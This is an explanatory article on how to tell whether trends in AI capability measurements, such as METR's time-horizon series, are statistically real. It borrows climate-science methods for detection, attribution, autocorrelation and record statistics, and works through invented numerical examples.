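# When an apparent trend in AI capabilities or incidents is statistically real

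## What it means to detect a trend and to attribute it

Organisations that track artificial intelligence publish series of measurements, such as test scores, the length of the tasks that models can finish, the computation used to train them, and the number of reported accidents. Most of these series rise. A rise can reflect a real change in the world, but it can also come from chance, the choice of which models to measure, or a change in the test. Climate scientists faced the same problem with temperature records and developed a two-step procedure. They first show that something has changed, which they call detection, and then work out the cause, which they call attribution.

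The best-known AI claim of this kind is about the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

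People who repeat that figure usually mean that the horizon has risen. They often also mean that the rise has sped up, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. And they tend to have a cause in mind, such as more computing power, better training methods, or AI systems that do part of the research themselves. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, which can be good for one and poor for another. For example, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated how much faster the AI company Anthropic's internal capability scores were rising, and thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence for that cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration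 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings.

### Detection, attribution and emergence

The standard definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In *Chapter 1* of the panel's 2021 report on physical science, Chen, Rojas and colleagues define detection as demonstrating that some aspect of the climate has changed "in some defined statistical sense", without giving a reason for the change. A change counts as detected if the climate's internal variation alone would have had only a small probability of producing it (the chapter gives 10% as an example limit). Attribution means evaluating how much each of several causes contributed to the change, and a complete attribution includes a statement of confidence.

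The philosopher of science Corey Dethier writes the idea as a sum:

observed data = signal + noise

The signal is the system's response to some outside cause, and the noise is the variation the system would show anyway. Dethier explains in *Calibrating Statistical Tools* that a detection study only has to establish that the signal is not zero, while an attribution study has to establish which causes could have produced a signal of this shape. Average global temperature is a poor guide to the cause of warming, because a brighter sun and more carbon dioxide would both raise it. But a brighter sun would have more effect on the upper atmosphere, while carbon dioxide traps heat lower down. Climate scientists therefore compare the observed pattern of warming with the pattern their models predict for each cause, a method called fingerprinting. Similarly, more computing power and better algorithms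 would both lengthen AI time horizons, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at the horizon curve alone.

Chen and colleagues also describe the steps of an attribution in order. Researchers state exactly which change they are attributing to which causes, list the plausible drivers, and explain how each could have contributed to the change. They then choose indicators and check the quality of the data on both the change and the drivers. In many methods, they next compare what happened with a counterfactual world without the driver. Confidence increases when more than one method gives the same answer.

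Detection and attribution both differ from emergence, which means that a change has grown larger than the ordinary range of variation. Climate scientists measure emergence as a ratio of signal to noise and pick a threshold, commonly one or two; an IPCC map of regional warming uses two. *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution* (Rice, 2025) describes a public dispute in which some commentators confused these ideas, taking an IPCC table about the emergence of changes in extreme weather as proof that scientists had not yet detected most of those changes. Rice replies that scientists can detect a trend and identify its cause well before it emerges.

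A trend can be detected before it has emerged. In an invented record of 100 yearly values, the trend rises by 0.9 units in all, and individual years scatter around it by about 1 unit. The total rise is smaller than the scatter, so the change has not emerged even at a threshold of one. But the estimate of the trend uses all 100 values, and their deviations largely cancel. The uncertainty in the total rise is therefore only about 0.34 units, and because the rise is 2.6 times that, most statisticians would call it detected. A large change, on the other hand, can be hard to see where variation is large. Chen and colleagues report that warming stands out more clearly in the tropics than in the Arctic, even though the tropics have warmed less, because tropical temperatures vary less from year to year.

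### A small series, worked through

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Six models are released at equal intervals and score 41, 42, 41, 49, 46 and 51 on the same test. The best-fitting straight line rises by 2 points per release, and this slope is the estimate of the signal. The scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which is the estimate of the noise.

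To test whether models that were not improving could have produced these scores, an analyst needs a null model, which describes how the data would behave if the claimed change had not happened. Here, the null model is that ability stays constant and each score varies randomly around a fixed average, independently of the others. The analyst also needs the standard error of the slope, which is the typical distance between the estimated slope and the true one if the exercise were repeated many times with fresh noise. For these six scores, it is 0.59 points per release.

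A 95% confidence interval extends some number of standard errors to either side of the estimate. That number is close to 2 with plenty of data, but six scores give only a rough estimate of the noise, so here it is 2.8, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points per release. Intervals built this way contain the true slope in 95% of repetitions. This one excludes zero, and under the null model a slope at least this steep, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time. The analyst has therefore detected a rise by the usual 5% standard.

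That standard sometimes produces false alarms. An analyst who applies it to twenty tests on which nothing has changed should expect to report one trend that does not exist.

Suppose the analyst had stopped after four models. The fitted slope would have been steeper, at 2.3 points per release, but with a standard error of 1.35 and a multiplier of 4.3, the interval would have run from a fall of 3.5 points per release to a rise of 8.1. The analyst could not have reported a trend, but would also have been wrong to report that there was none, since an interval that wide is compatible with very fast progress. If models really were improving, the failure to detect it would be a missed change.

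Power is the probability that a study will detect a change of a given size if the change is real. If the true rise is 2 points per release and the noise is as above, power is about 73% with six scores but only about 19% with four, so about four out of five studies with four scores would miss the improvement. A report of "no significant trend" therefore means little unless the reader knows how large a trend the study could have detected.

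Climate simulations show the same effect on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues describe 100 runs of a single climate model with identical greenhouse gas emissions, differing only in the timing of natural fluctuations. All of them warm in the long run, but within one 11-year stretch global temperature rises in some and falls in others. In AI, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on this test's format, which gives models no external tools. It also notes that the data cover only about a year before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and so have limited power to detect a change in the trend. Progress on WeirdML V2 may not have accelerated,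 or it may have accelerated without the analysis detecting it.

### Four kinds of AI series

The most quoted series is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. METR estimates it from the model's successes and failures on software tasks that skilled people have already been timed doing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the tasks it was then using.

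Capability indices combine many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers public models, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which adds its own benchmarks and unreleased models. The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated is in AECI scores. The units of these indices are a matter of convention. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that all measures of AI capability have this problem, because no existing scale guarantees that each extra point represents the same amount of extra ability, whereas each extra degree Celsius represents the same amount of extra heat.

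Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many developers do not publish it, so outsiders often estimate it from the hardware and the length of the training run. Training compute is rising, and it is also a leading candidate for the cause of other upward trends.

Incident counts record how many harmful or alarming events people report in a given period. They depend on how dangerous the systems are, how much people use them (the exposure), and how readily they report incidents. A count can therefore double even as each hour of use becomes safer.

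### How AI data differ from climate data

Climate scientists have regular thermometer readings from 1850 onwards, with near-global coverage. METR's time-horizon series starts in 2019 and contains a few dozen models. New points can be added only when companies release models, and METR does not measure every release. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 have all been on its list of recent models without a horizon. The set of tasks used to measure the models also changes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and left the ones from before 2023 on the old scale. Weather stations move and thermometers change too, but climate scientists have far more overlapping records to help them correct for this.

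A harder problem is that analysts of AI data have no control world. Climate scientists run their models under pre-industrial conditions to see what temperature trends arise without human influence, and they use those trends as the null model. Nobody can rerun the years since 2019 with computing power held constant, so an analyst of AI data has to assume a null model, such as a steady doubling time with independent noise around it.

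Even in climate science, where simulations of natural variability exist, the strength of a detection can depend heavily on the estimate of the noise. In *Robust detection of forced warming*, Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021) compared the observed warming of 0.76°C between 1980 and 2019 with the 40-year trends in pre-industrial simulations. The same observed trend was at least about five standard deviations in size when compared with climate models that have little natural variability, but about two when compared with some of those that have a lot. They also showed that the warming is still detectable even if long-term variability is twice what the models simulate. Analysts of AI trends can likewise repeat a test with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the noise.

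Unlike the weather, AI capabilities can change in response to how they are measured, because developers see the benchmarks and train for them. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have explicitly targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way. A real rise in scores can therefore reflect improvement in particular areas rather than in general ability.

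The large size of AI trends helps offset these difficulties. A doubling every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 amounts to about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. In a re-analysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worst case, where the earliest horizons were too low by that factor and the latest too high, about eight of the ten doublings would remain. Analysts therefore don't need subtle statistics to conclude that horizons on these tasks have risen. A change in the doubling time is a much smaller signal, and analysts must detect it from the few models released since the supposed change, so the shortness of the series matters a great deal.

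As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the whole climate procedure to AI data, explicitly modelling ordinary variation, predicting a pattern for each candidate cause, and dividing the observed change among those causes. Researchers have done parts of it. Epoch AI's search for breaks is a form of detection, and METR's work at Anthropic attempts attribution, using expert judgement of internal evidence where a climate scientist would use simulations.

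## Why successive AI results are not independent evidence

The test on the six invented scores assumed that each score varies around the trend independently of the others. If so, knowing that one model scored 3 points above the line doesn't help predict whether the next will score above or below it. The scores of successive AI models are rarely independent. A developer often builds several releases on the same trained network, so the network's quality moves all their scores above or below the trend together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that developers design each model to improve on its predecessors and train most models on overlapping collections of internet text.

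The measurements also share sources of error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's tests of 26 AI systems on the same 228 tasks. If the human completion times for the one-hour tasks are wrong, the error affects every model with a horizon near one hour, and most of those models came out at around the same time. METR's standard method also treats separate runs of a model as independent. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", although they add that the fitted success curves may still be right. They also find that the method does not build the upward trend into the results, because it does not use release dates to estimate the horizons.

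### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

Autocorrelation is the tendency of neighbouring values in a series to depart from the trend in the same direction. The simplest description of it, called first-order autocorrelation, splits each deviation from the trend into two parts:

deviation now = φ × previous deviation + new shock

The number φ (phi) is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next value. If φ is 0.6 and one model scores 5 points above the trend line, the best guess is that the next model will score 3 points above it and the one after that 1.8 points above it.

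Correlated deviations cancel less than independent ones, because each one resembles its neighbours on both sides. Adding up the correlations in both directions gives 1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …), which equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). In a long series, the variance of an estimated average or slope grows by about this factor. Dividing the number of observations n by the same factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information:

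n_eff ≈ n × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

With 24 observations and a φ of 0.6, the effective sample size is 24 × 0.4/1.6 = 6. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so having a quarter as many observations roughly doubles the standard error. A slope that seemed to be three standard errors from zero is only one and a half away. The confidence interval also needs the multiplier for six observations, 2.8, instead of the 2.1 for 24. Together, the two corrections make the interval more than two and a half times as wide.

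To estimate φ, the analyst fits the trend, takes the residuals (the distances of the scores from the fitted line), and correlates each residual with the next. Using the raw scores would make the estimate too high, because a trend makes neighbouring scores similar even when the noise is independent. In a short series, the estimate from residuals tends to be too low, because the fitted line follows some of the slow variation in the noise. A standard approximation for the average error with a straight-line fit is −(2 + 4φ)/n, where n is the number of observations. With 24 observations and a true φ of 0.6, the typical estimate is therefore about 0.42, which implies about ten effective observations when there are six.

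Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences in layer-average atmospheric temperature*, applied the correction to temperatures high in the atmosphere. They had 60 seasonal averages for 1979 to 1993 from each of 13 satellite and weather-balloon datasets. The residuals had autocorrelations between about 0.6 and 0.86, which left only 5 to 15 effective observations. When the residuals were treated as independent, the lower-stratosphere trend was significant at the 10% level in 12 of the 13 datasets. After the correction, it was significant in only one. In simulations they cite, even the corrected test produces somewhat too many false positives, though far fewer than the uncorrected test.

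The correction widens the confidence interval in both directions. In one satellite record of the lower atmosphere from 1979 to 1998, the estimated trend was a warming of 0.061°C per decade, with a 95% interval of ±0.069°C without the correction and ±0.229°C with it. Both intervals include zero, so neither establishes that there was warming. But the corrected interval also includes warming of almost 0.3°C per decade, which the uncorrected one appears to rule out.

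Correlation between benchmarks also reduces information. For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores of 19 models against release date, then compared the residuals across benchmarks. Their average correlation was 0.71, so a model that beat the trend on one benchmark usually beat it on the others. For m measures with an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent measures is m/(1 + (m − 1)r), which here is about 1.3. The agreement probably reflects real differences between models, since a stronger model should do better on everything. But if all five benchmarks jump with the same release, an analyst who wants to know whether the trend has changed cannot count them as five confirmations.

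### How long it takes to detect a trend

Environmental scientists who plan a monitoring station need to know in advance how many years of data will reveal a trend of a given size. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked this out for measurements such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. They count a trend as detected when the estimate is more than two standard errors from zero, and they want a 90% chance of detecting it. The true trend then has to be about 3.3 standard errors in size: 2 to reach the threshold, and another 1.3 so that nine estimates in ten clear it. For monthly data, the number of years needed is

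n* = [3.3 × (σ/|ω|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ω is the trend per year. To detect a change of 5% per decade through monthly noise of 10%, a station needs 16.3 years if the noise is independent and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5.

AI results do not arrive monthly, so the formula needs adapting. Suppose there are k evenly spaced observations a year for n years. The precision of a slope depends on how far the observations lie from the middle of the period, and the squares of those distances add up to about kn³/12. The standard error of the slope is therefore

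σ × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) × √(12/(kn³))

When k is 12, the twelves cancel and setting the trend equal to 3.3 standard errors gives the monthly formula. For any other k, one more factor remains:

n* = [3.3 × (σ/|ω|) × √(12/k) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

In an invented example, the best models gain 15 points a year on a benchmark, with a residual spread of 3 points, a φ of 0.5 and four releases a year. The product inside the brackets is 3.3 × 0.2 × 1.73 × 1.73 = 1.98, so n* is about 1.6 years. A trend of 5 points a year would take about 3.3 years to detect. These figures are optimistic for AI because 1.6 years contains only six or seven releases, and with so few, an estimate must be well over two standard errors from zero to be significant.

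The formula also takes φ as known. Weatherhead and colleagues use ozone data from Tateno, Japan, to show how much uncertainty in φ matters. The formula gives 13.6 years for Tateno, but if φ were estimated from two years of monthly data, the 95% interval would be 9 to 20 years. Their method gives a wider range, relative to the estimate, for the invented benchmark. If φ were estimated from 12 releases, the range around the 1.6 years would be 0.8 to 3.1 years.

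Measuring more often may not help analysts detect a trend sooner. It reduces the factor √(12/k), but it usually also raises φ, because observations closer together in time are usually more alike. If deviations fade with calendar time and φ is 0.5 from one quarter to the next, it is about 0.79 from one month to the next, since 0.79³ is about 0.5. With 12 observations a year and a φ of 0.79, the formula again gives 1.6 years. An analyst who switched from quarterly to monthly observations but kept φ at 0.5 would calculate 1.1 years, which is too short.

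### A fixed trend or a random walk

In the cases discussed so far, deviations from the trend fade. A model may score above the trend line, and the next few are then likely to as well, but the series eventually returns to the line. A random walk with drift has no line to return to. Each value equals the previous one plus an average step (the drift) and a shock, and the shock carries over into all later values. If a company discovers a training method that permanently improves its models, and later models build on it, the discovery is closer to a random-walk shock than to a temporary deviation.

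Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the two models as follows, where y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the rate of change, and e and n are independent noise:

fixed trend: y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

random walk with drift: y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Unrolling the second equation gives y(t) = y(0) + μt plus the sum of all the shocks so far. The two models have the same average path, but under the random walk the series can wander further and further from it.

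A fixed trend with independent noise and a random walk with drift also imply very different uncertainty about the growth rate. With a fixed trend and noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the growth per step is about σ√12/n^1.5 for n observations, which falls quickly as data accumulate. With a random walk, the best estimate of the drift is the average step, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps. The values in between do not affect it. If single steps have a standard deviation of K, the standard error is K divided by the square root of the number of steps, which falls much more slowly.

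Suppose, for illustration, that twelve models appear at three-month intervals and that their time horizons double every six months on average, or half a doubling per release. They scatter around the fitted line by 0.4 doublings, about 32% in either direction. If the noise is independent, the steps between successive models have a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or 0.57 doublings. The two models then give these results for the same amount of scatter from one release to the next:

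| Assumption | Standard error, doublings per release | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend plus independent noise | 0.03 | 5.2 to 7.1 months |
| Random walk with drift | 0.17 | 3.4 to 25 months |

Both intervals exclude a growth rate of zero, so the analyst detects a rise either way. But only the first is narrow enough to distinguish a doubling time of six months from one of four or twelve months.

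The correlation between successive steps, meaning the changes from one release to the next, can help show which statistical model is right and therefore which row to believe. If the trend is fixed and the noise is independent, a release above the trend line is usually followed by a smaller step as the series returns to the line, and successive steps have a correlation of −0.5. For a random walk, the correlation is zero. But twelve releases give only eleven steps, and a correlation estimated from eleven values has a standard error of about 0.3, so the two cases are less than two standard errors apart. If the noise around the fixed trend has a φ of 0.6, the expected correlation is −0.2, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few steps.

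Irregular release dates make the test weaker still. Under a random walk, a nine-month gap allows more shocks than a one-month gap, so the analyst has to adjust steps for their length before comparing them, and the right adjustment depends on which model is true. The main remedy is to wait for a longer record. The economists Perron and Shiller found in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis* that the power of two common tests depends more on the span of time the data cover than on the number of observations.

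Farmer and Lafond had the same difficulty with cost data. Most of their series were much too short for a formal test, so they pooled 53 improving technologies, from transistors to industrial chemicals, and compared how well the two models would have forecast past costs. The random walk did better on average, particularly over short periods. In their data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of 0.84 logarithmic units a year over 13 years, but the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.83. The random-walk formula then gives a standard error of 0.24 for the average, so the underlying halving time could be anything from six months to a little over two years.

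Nobody knows whether AI capability scores follow the same pattern as technology costs, but the result for technology costs is a reason not to assume a fixed trend by default. Cohn and Lins (2005) argue in *Naturally Trendy*, a study of climate and river records, that the significance of a trend always depends on subjective assumptions about the random process behind the data. Analysts can at least make the assumption visible by reporting the growth rate under both models. They can also use the methods Canjels and Watson (1997) developed for national income in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors* to calculate a confidence interval for the growth rate that accounts for uncertainty about how long shocks last.

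The long rise in time horizons would be hard to explain by chance even under the harsher assumption that shocks accumulate. If thirty successive steps each varied by 0.57 doublings, as in the illustration, the accumulated shocks would typically amount to about three doublings, while the observed rise from 2019 to early 2025 was about ten.

### Adding rows without adding information

The way analysts prepare the data can also create dependence. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, it prepared each of its four measures in four ways:

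- *State of the art on release* keeps only models that scored strictly higher than every earlier one.
- *Named releases* keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and leaves out minor variants.
- *Daily max* has one row for every day, which holds the best score that any model had reached by then.
- *Daily interpolated* also has one row per day, but draws a straight line from each record to the next.

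A daily version turns ten record-setting models over 500 days into 500 rows, but the 490 additional rows follow from the original ten. Treating all 500 as independent in a regression would give a standard error about seven times too small. Santer and colleagues found a milder effect in temperature data. When they divided 20 years of satellite readings into 80 seasons, the uncorrected interval for the trend shrank from ±0.127°C per decade to ±0.069°C, although both intervals came from the same 20 years of weather. After they corrected for autocorrelation, the seasonal data gave no advantage.

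Epoch AI compares trend curves by how well each predicts later data, and does not calculate standard errors from the daily rows. It checks the ranking of the curves by removing blocks of consecutive days that make up 10% of the series. Removing single days would not test the ranking, because neighbouring rows contain almost the same information.

Daily rows also give each stretch of time equal weight, however many models appeared in it. But as Epoch AI itself points out, carrying scores forward can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. Suppose the best score developers could achieve rises by one point a month, and they release a model every six months in the first year and every month in the second. In the first year, the best released score falls up to six points behind the achievable score before each new release, and is three points behind on average. In the second year,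 it is half a point behind on average. The daily series therefore gains an extra 2.5 points between the two years, though the underlying rate never changed. Interpolating between records removes most of this effect.

Epoch AI found that its main conclusions held for all four versions, so they are unlikely to result from one arbitrary choice of format. But the four results are not independent replications, because three of the versions use exactly the same record-setting models and the fourth includes many of them.

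### Records and the number of attempts

Much of the evidence on AI progress comes from frontier series, which contain only models that beat every earlier model when released. Such a series is a running maximum, so it cannot fall. A line fitted through it slopes upwards whether or not models in general are getting better, so a slope of zero is the wrong null model. A more useful null model is that the quality of new models has not changed and developers have made more of them.

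Probability theory gives exact predictions for that case. Suppose that every release is an independent draw from the same distribution of quality. The first release sets a record automatically. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, and the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, because each of the ten is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records in 100 releases is therefore

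1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

with a standard deviation of about 1.9. On average, 2.9 of these records come from the first ten releases. At a constant pace of releases, new records become rare. But if the total number of releases doubles every year, about 0.7 new records can be expected each year indefinitely, and the frontier keeps moving up although the average model never improves.

If the quality of releases follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. Going from 10 to 100 releases therefore raises the expected best by about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by about another 0.7.

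A simple test for a trend is to count the releases that set records. The count does not depend on how a benchmark spaces its scores. If quality is not changing, 30 releases will set an average of 4.0 records, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If 12 of the 30 set records, the number of attempts alone is not a plausible explanation. The test requires a list of all the releases, including those nobody measured because they were clearly behind. It also assumes that the releases are independent, but a company can set several records from one advance by publishing a string of small updates to its leading model.

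Measurement error also pushes records up. The model with the highest measured score is more likely than the others to have been lucky on the test, and that luck inflates the record until another model beats it. This matters most when the leading models are close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale. On that scale, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. The gap between first and tenth was about four months of progress, so luck could easily decide which model held the record.

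The same figures suggest that more attempts cannot explain much of the long-term trend. Even if the standard deviation among serious competitors were 0.2 units, a tenfold increase in their number would raise the expected best by only about 0.2 units, again about four months of progress. The number of attempts would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to account for three years of progress at the observed rate, or 1.65 units.

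A direct comparison holds the number of attempts constant. Suppose that 10 models appear in one year and 100 in the next, and that scores in both years have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. The expected best score rises from 62 to 70. If the analyst repeatedly picks 10 of the second year's 100 models at random and averages the best scores of these groups, the result is about 62, so the gain came entirely from the larger number of attempts. If the mean had risen to 60, the same procedure would have given 72. The analyst can also calculate this average exactly, without sampling. If the N scores of a year are ranked from lowest to highest, the i-th score is the best of a random group of m with probability C(i − 1, m − 1)/C(N, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability.

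Another option is to look at all models rather than only the best, because more attempts raise the maximum but not the median. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If quality had not changed and the models were independent, the correlation would be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The models are not independent, but even if they carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the standard deviation would be 0.23, and 0.88 would still be almost four times that. Newer models are therefore better in general, and the frontier has not risen only because there were more attempts.

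That comparison depends on which models enter the data. Companies choose which models to submit to public leaderboards, so *One Capability or Many?* (2026) limits its conclusions to the models on the leaderboard it analysed. If a company used to test two candidate models for each one it published and now tests twenty, each published model is the best of a larger batch, and the median score of published models rises with the number of unpublished candidates. Fixing the selection rule in advance, as in Epoch AI's series of named releases, prevents analysts from choosing models by their scores, but it doesn't remove the effect of the company's own selection before release. To rule out this effect, analysts would need to know how many candidates each company trained and how all of them scored.

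## How errors in measured time horizons affect the trend

Every time horizon is an estimate, with errors in both the human task times and the model's results. These errors can distort a trend even when analysts have chosen the models fairly. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that changes long horizons by a larger factor than short ones alters it.

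### From task results to a doubling time

The method starts by timing people on tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and 7 machine learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where there was no usable time, researchers estimated one. In the later suite of 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed, 29% of the lengths are expert estimates of this kind.

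A model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's more recent description. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. A logistic curve, with its own parameters for each model, describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when t equals h. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family (a group of similar tasks), so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

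Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

h80 = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's results imply a β of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is calculated from these two numbers rather than measured separately. One quarter to the power of 1/0.6 is 0.099, so the 80% horizon was about 1.2 hours. With a β of 1, it would have been three hours. METR points out that two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

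A model with a 50% horizon of two hours tends to succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. A model's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

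METR's confidence intervals account for this with a hierarchical bootstrap. METR draws task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this range was 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is so high because the suite has few very long tasks, and none over 30 hours, to show at what length the model stops succeeding.

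The last step is a regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date:

log₂ h = a + b × date

If dates are in years, b is the number of doublings a year and 1/b is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. When they used 80% horizons, they got 204 days. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks and chance in individual attempts, but not for errors in the human times, the choice of curve, or the scatter of models around the line, including any autocorrelation.

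### Errors that all models share

Errors in the human times and the choice of tasks both affect all models with similar horizons at once. The choice of tasks matters because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any particular model.

If two horizons each have a standard error of σ on the logarithmic scale, and their errors have a correlation of r, the difference between them has a standard error of σ√(2(1 − r)). If σ is half a doubling, that standard error is 0.71 doublings when the errors are independent and 0.32 when r is 0.8. The correlation is probably weaker between models of very different ability, because their horizons depend on different tasks. The two-second horizon of GPT-2 (2019) depends on tasks that take seconds, while the 110-minute horizon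 of o3 (2025) depends on tasks that take hours.

In the simplest case, the error multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. Suppose the true horizons are 10, 40 and 160 minutes at one-year intervals, so they double every six months. If the people METR timed were half as fast as typical professionals, every task would count as twice as long, and the horizons would be measured as 20, 80 and 320 minutes. Each is still four times the one before, so the doubling time is still six months. On the logarithmic scale, the error adds the same constant to every point, which changes the intercept a in the regression but not the slope b.

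Errors of this type can be large. When Kwa and colleagues used a small set of tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Horizons measured in maintainers' hours would therefore be much shorter, but they would double just as fast if the ratio between the two groups' times were the same for tasks of every length.

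### Errors that grow with task length

Suppose instead that the 10-minute tasks have accurate lengths, but the error grows steadily with task length, so that a 160-minute task counts as 320 minutes. The measured horizons are then 10, 57 and 320 minutes. That is five doublings in two years instead of the real four, so the measured doubling time is 4.8 months. In general, if the measured length is proportional to the true length raised to the power 1 + c, the measured doubling time is the true one divided by 1 + c. Here c is 0.25, because the error adds one false doubling to four real ones. The same factor-of-two error spread over ten real doublings would shorten the doubling time by only 9%.

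A long trend can therefore tolerate errors that would seriously distort an estimate of recent growth. Most of METR's longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times, and METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in these estimates could make the 2025 speed-up look larger or smaller than it was.

Kwa and colleagues probably encountered such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems whose lengths annotators had estimated. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators had imagined an engineer who already knew the code, and they underestimated how long contractors took, most of all on the easiest problems. That lowers the measured horizons of weak models, which depend on easy problems, and so makes the trend steeper. This bias could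 explain the whole gap over one year only if the annotators had understated the easy problems about six times as much as the hard ones, so part of the gap may have another cause.

Changing the definition of the horizon can also change the slope of the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the success rate of the people METR timed. Under that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so the threshold falls as tasks get longer, and strong models gain more from the change than weak ones. The 1.9-month doubling time is for a different quantity, so it does not correct the 6.8-month figure.

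The time humans take to do a task is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. When they adjusted for this, some horizons between 2 and 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

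### METR's sensitivity analysis

In March 2026, METR examined how much its estimates depend on its own choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves (a technique called regularisation). For a strong model that succeeds at most of the suite, a shallower curve gives a longer 50% horizon. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the mistake had made recent progress look somewhat too fast.

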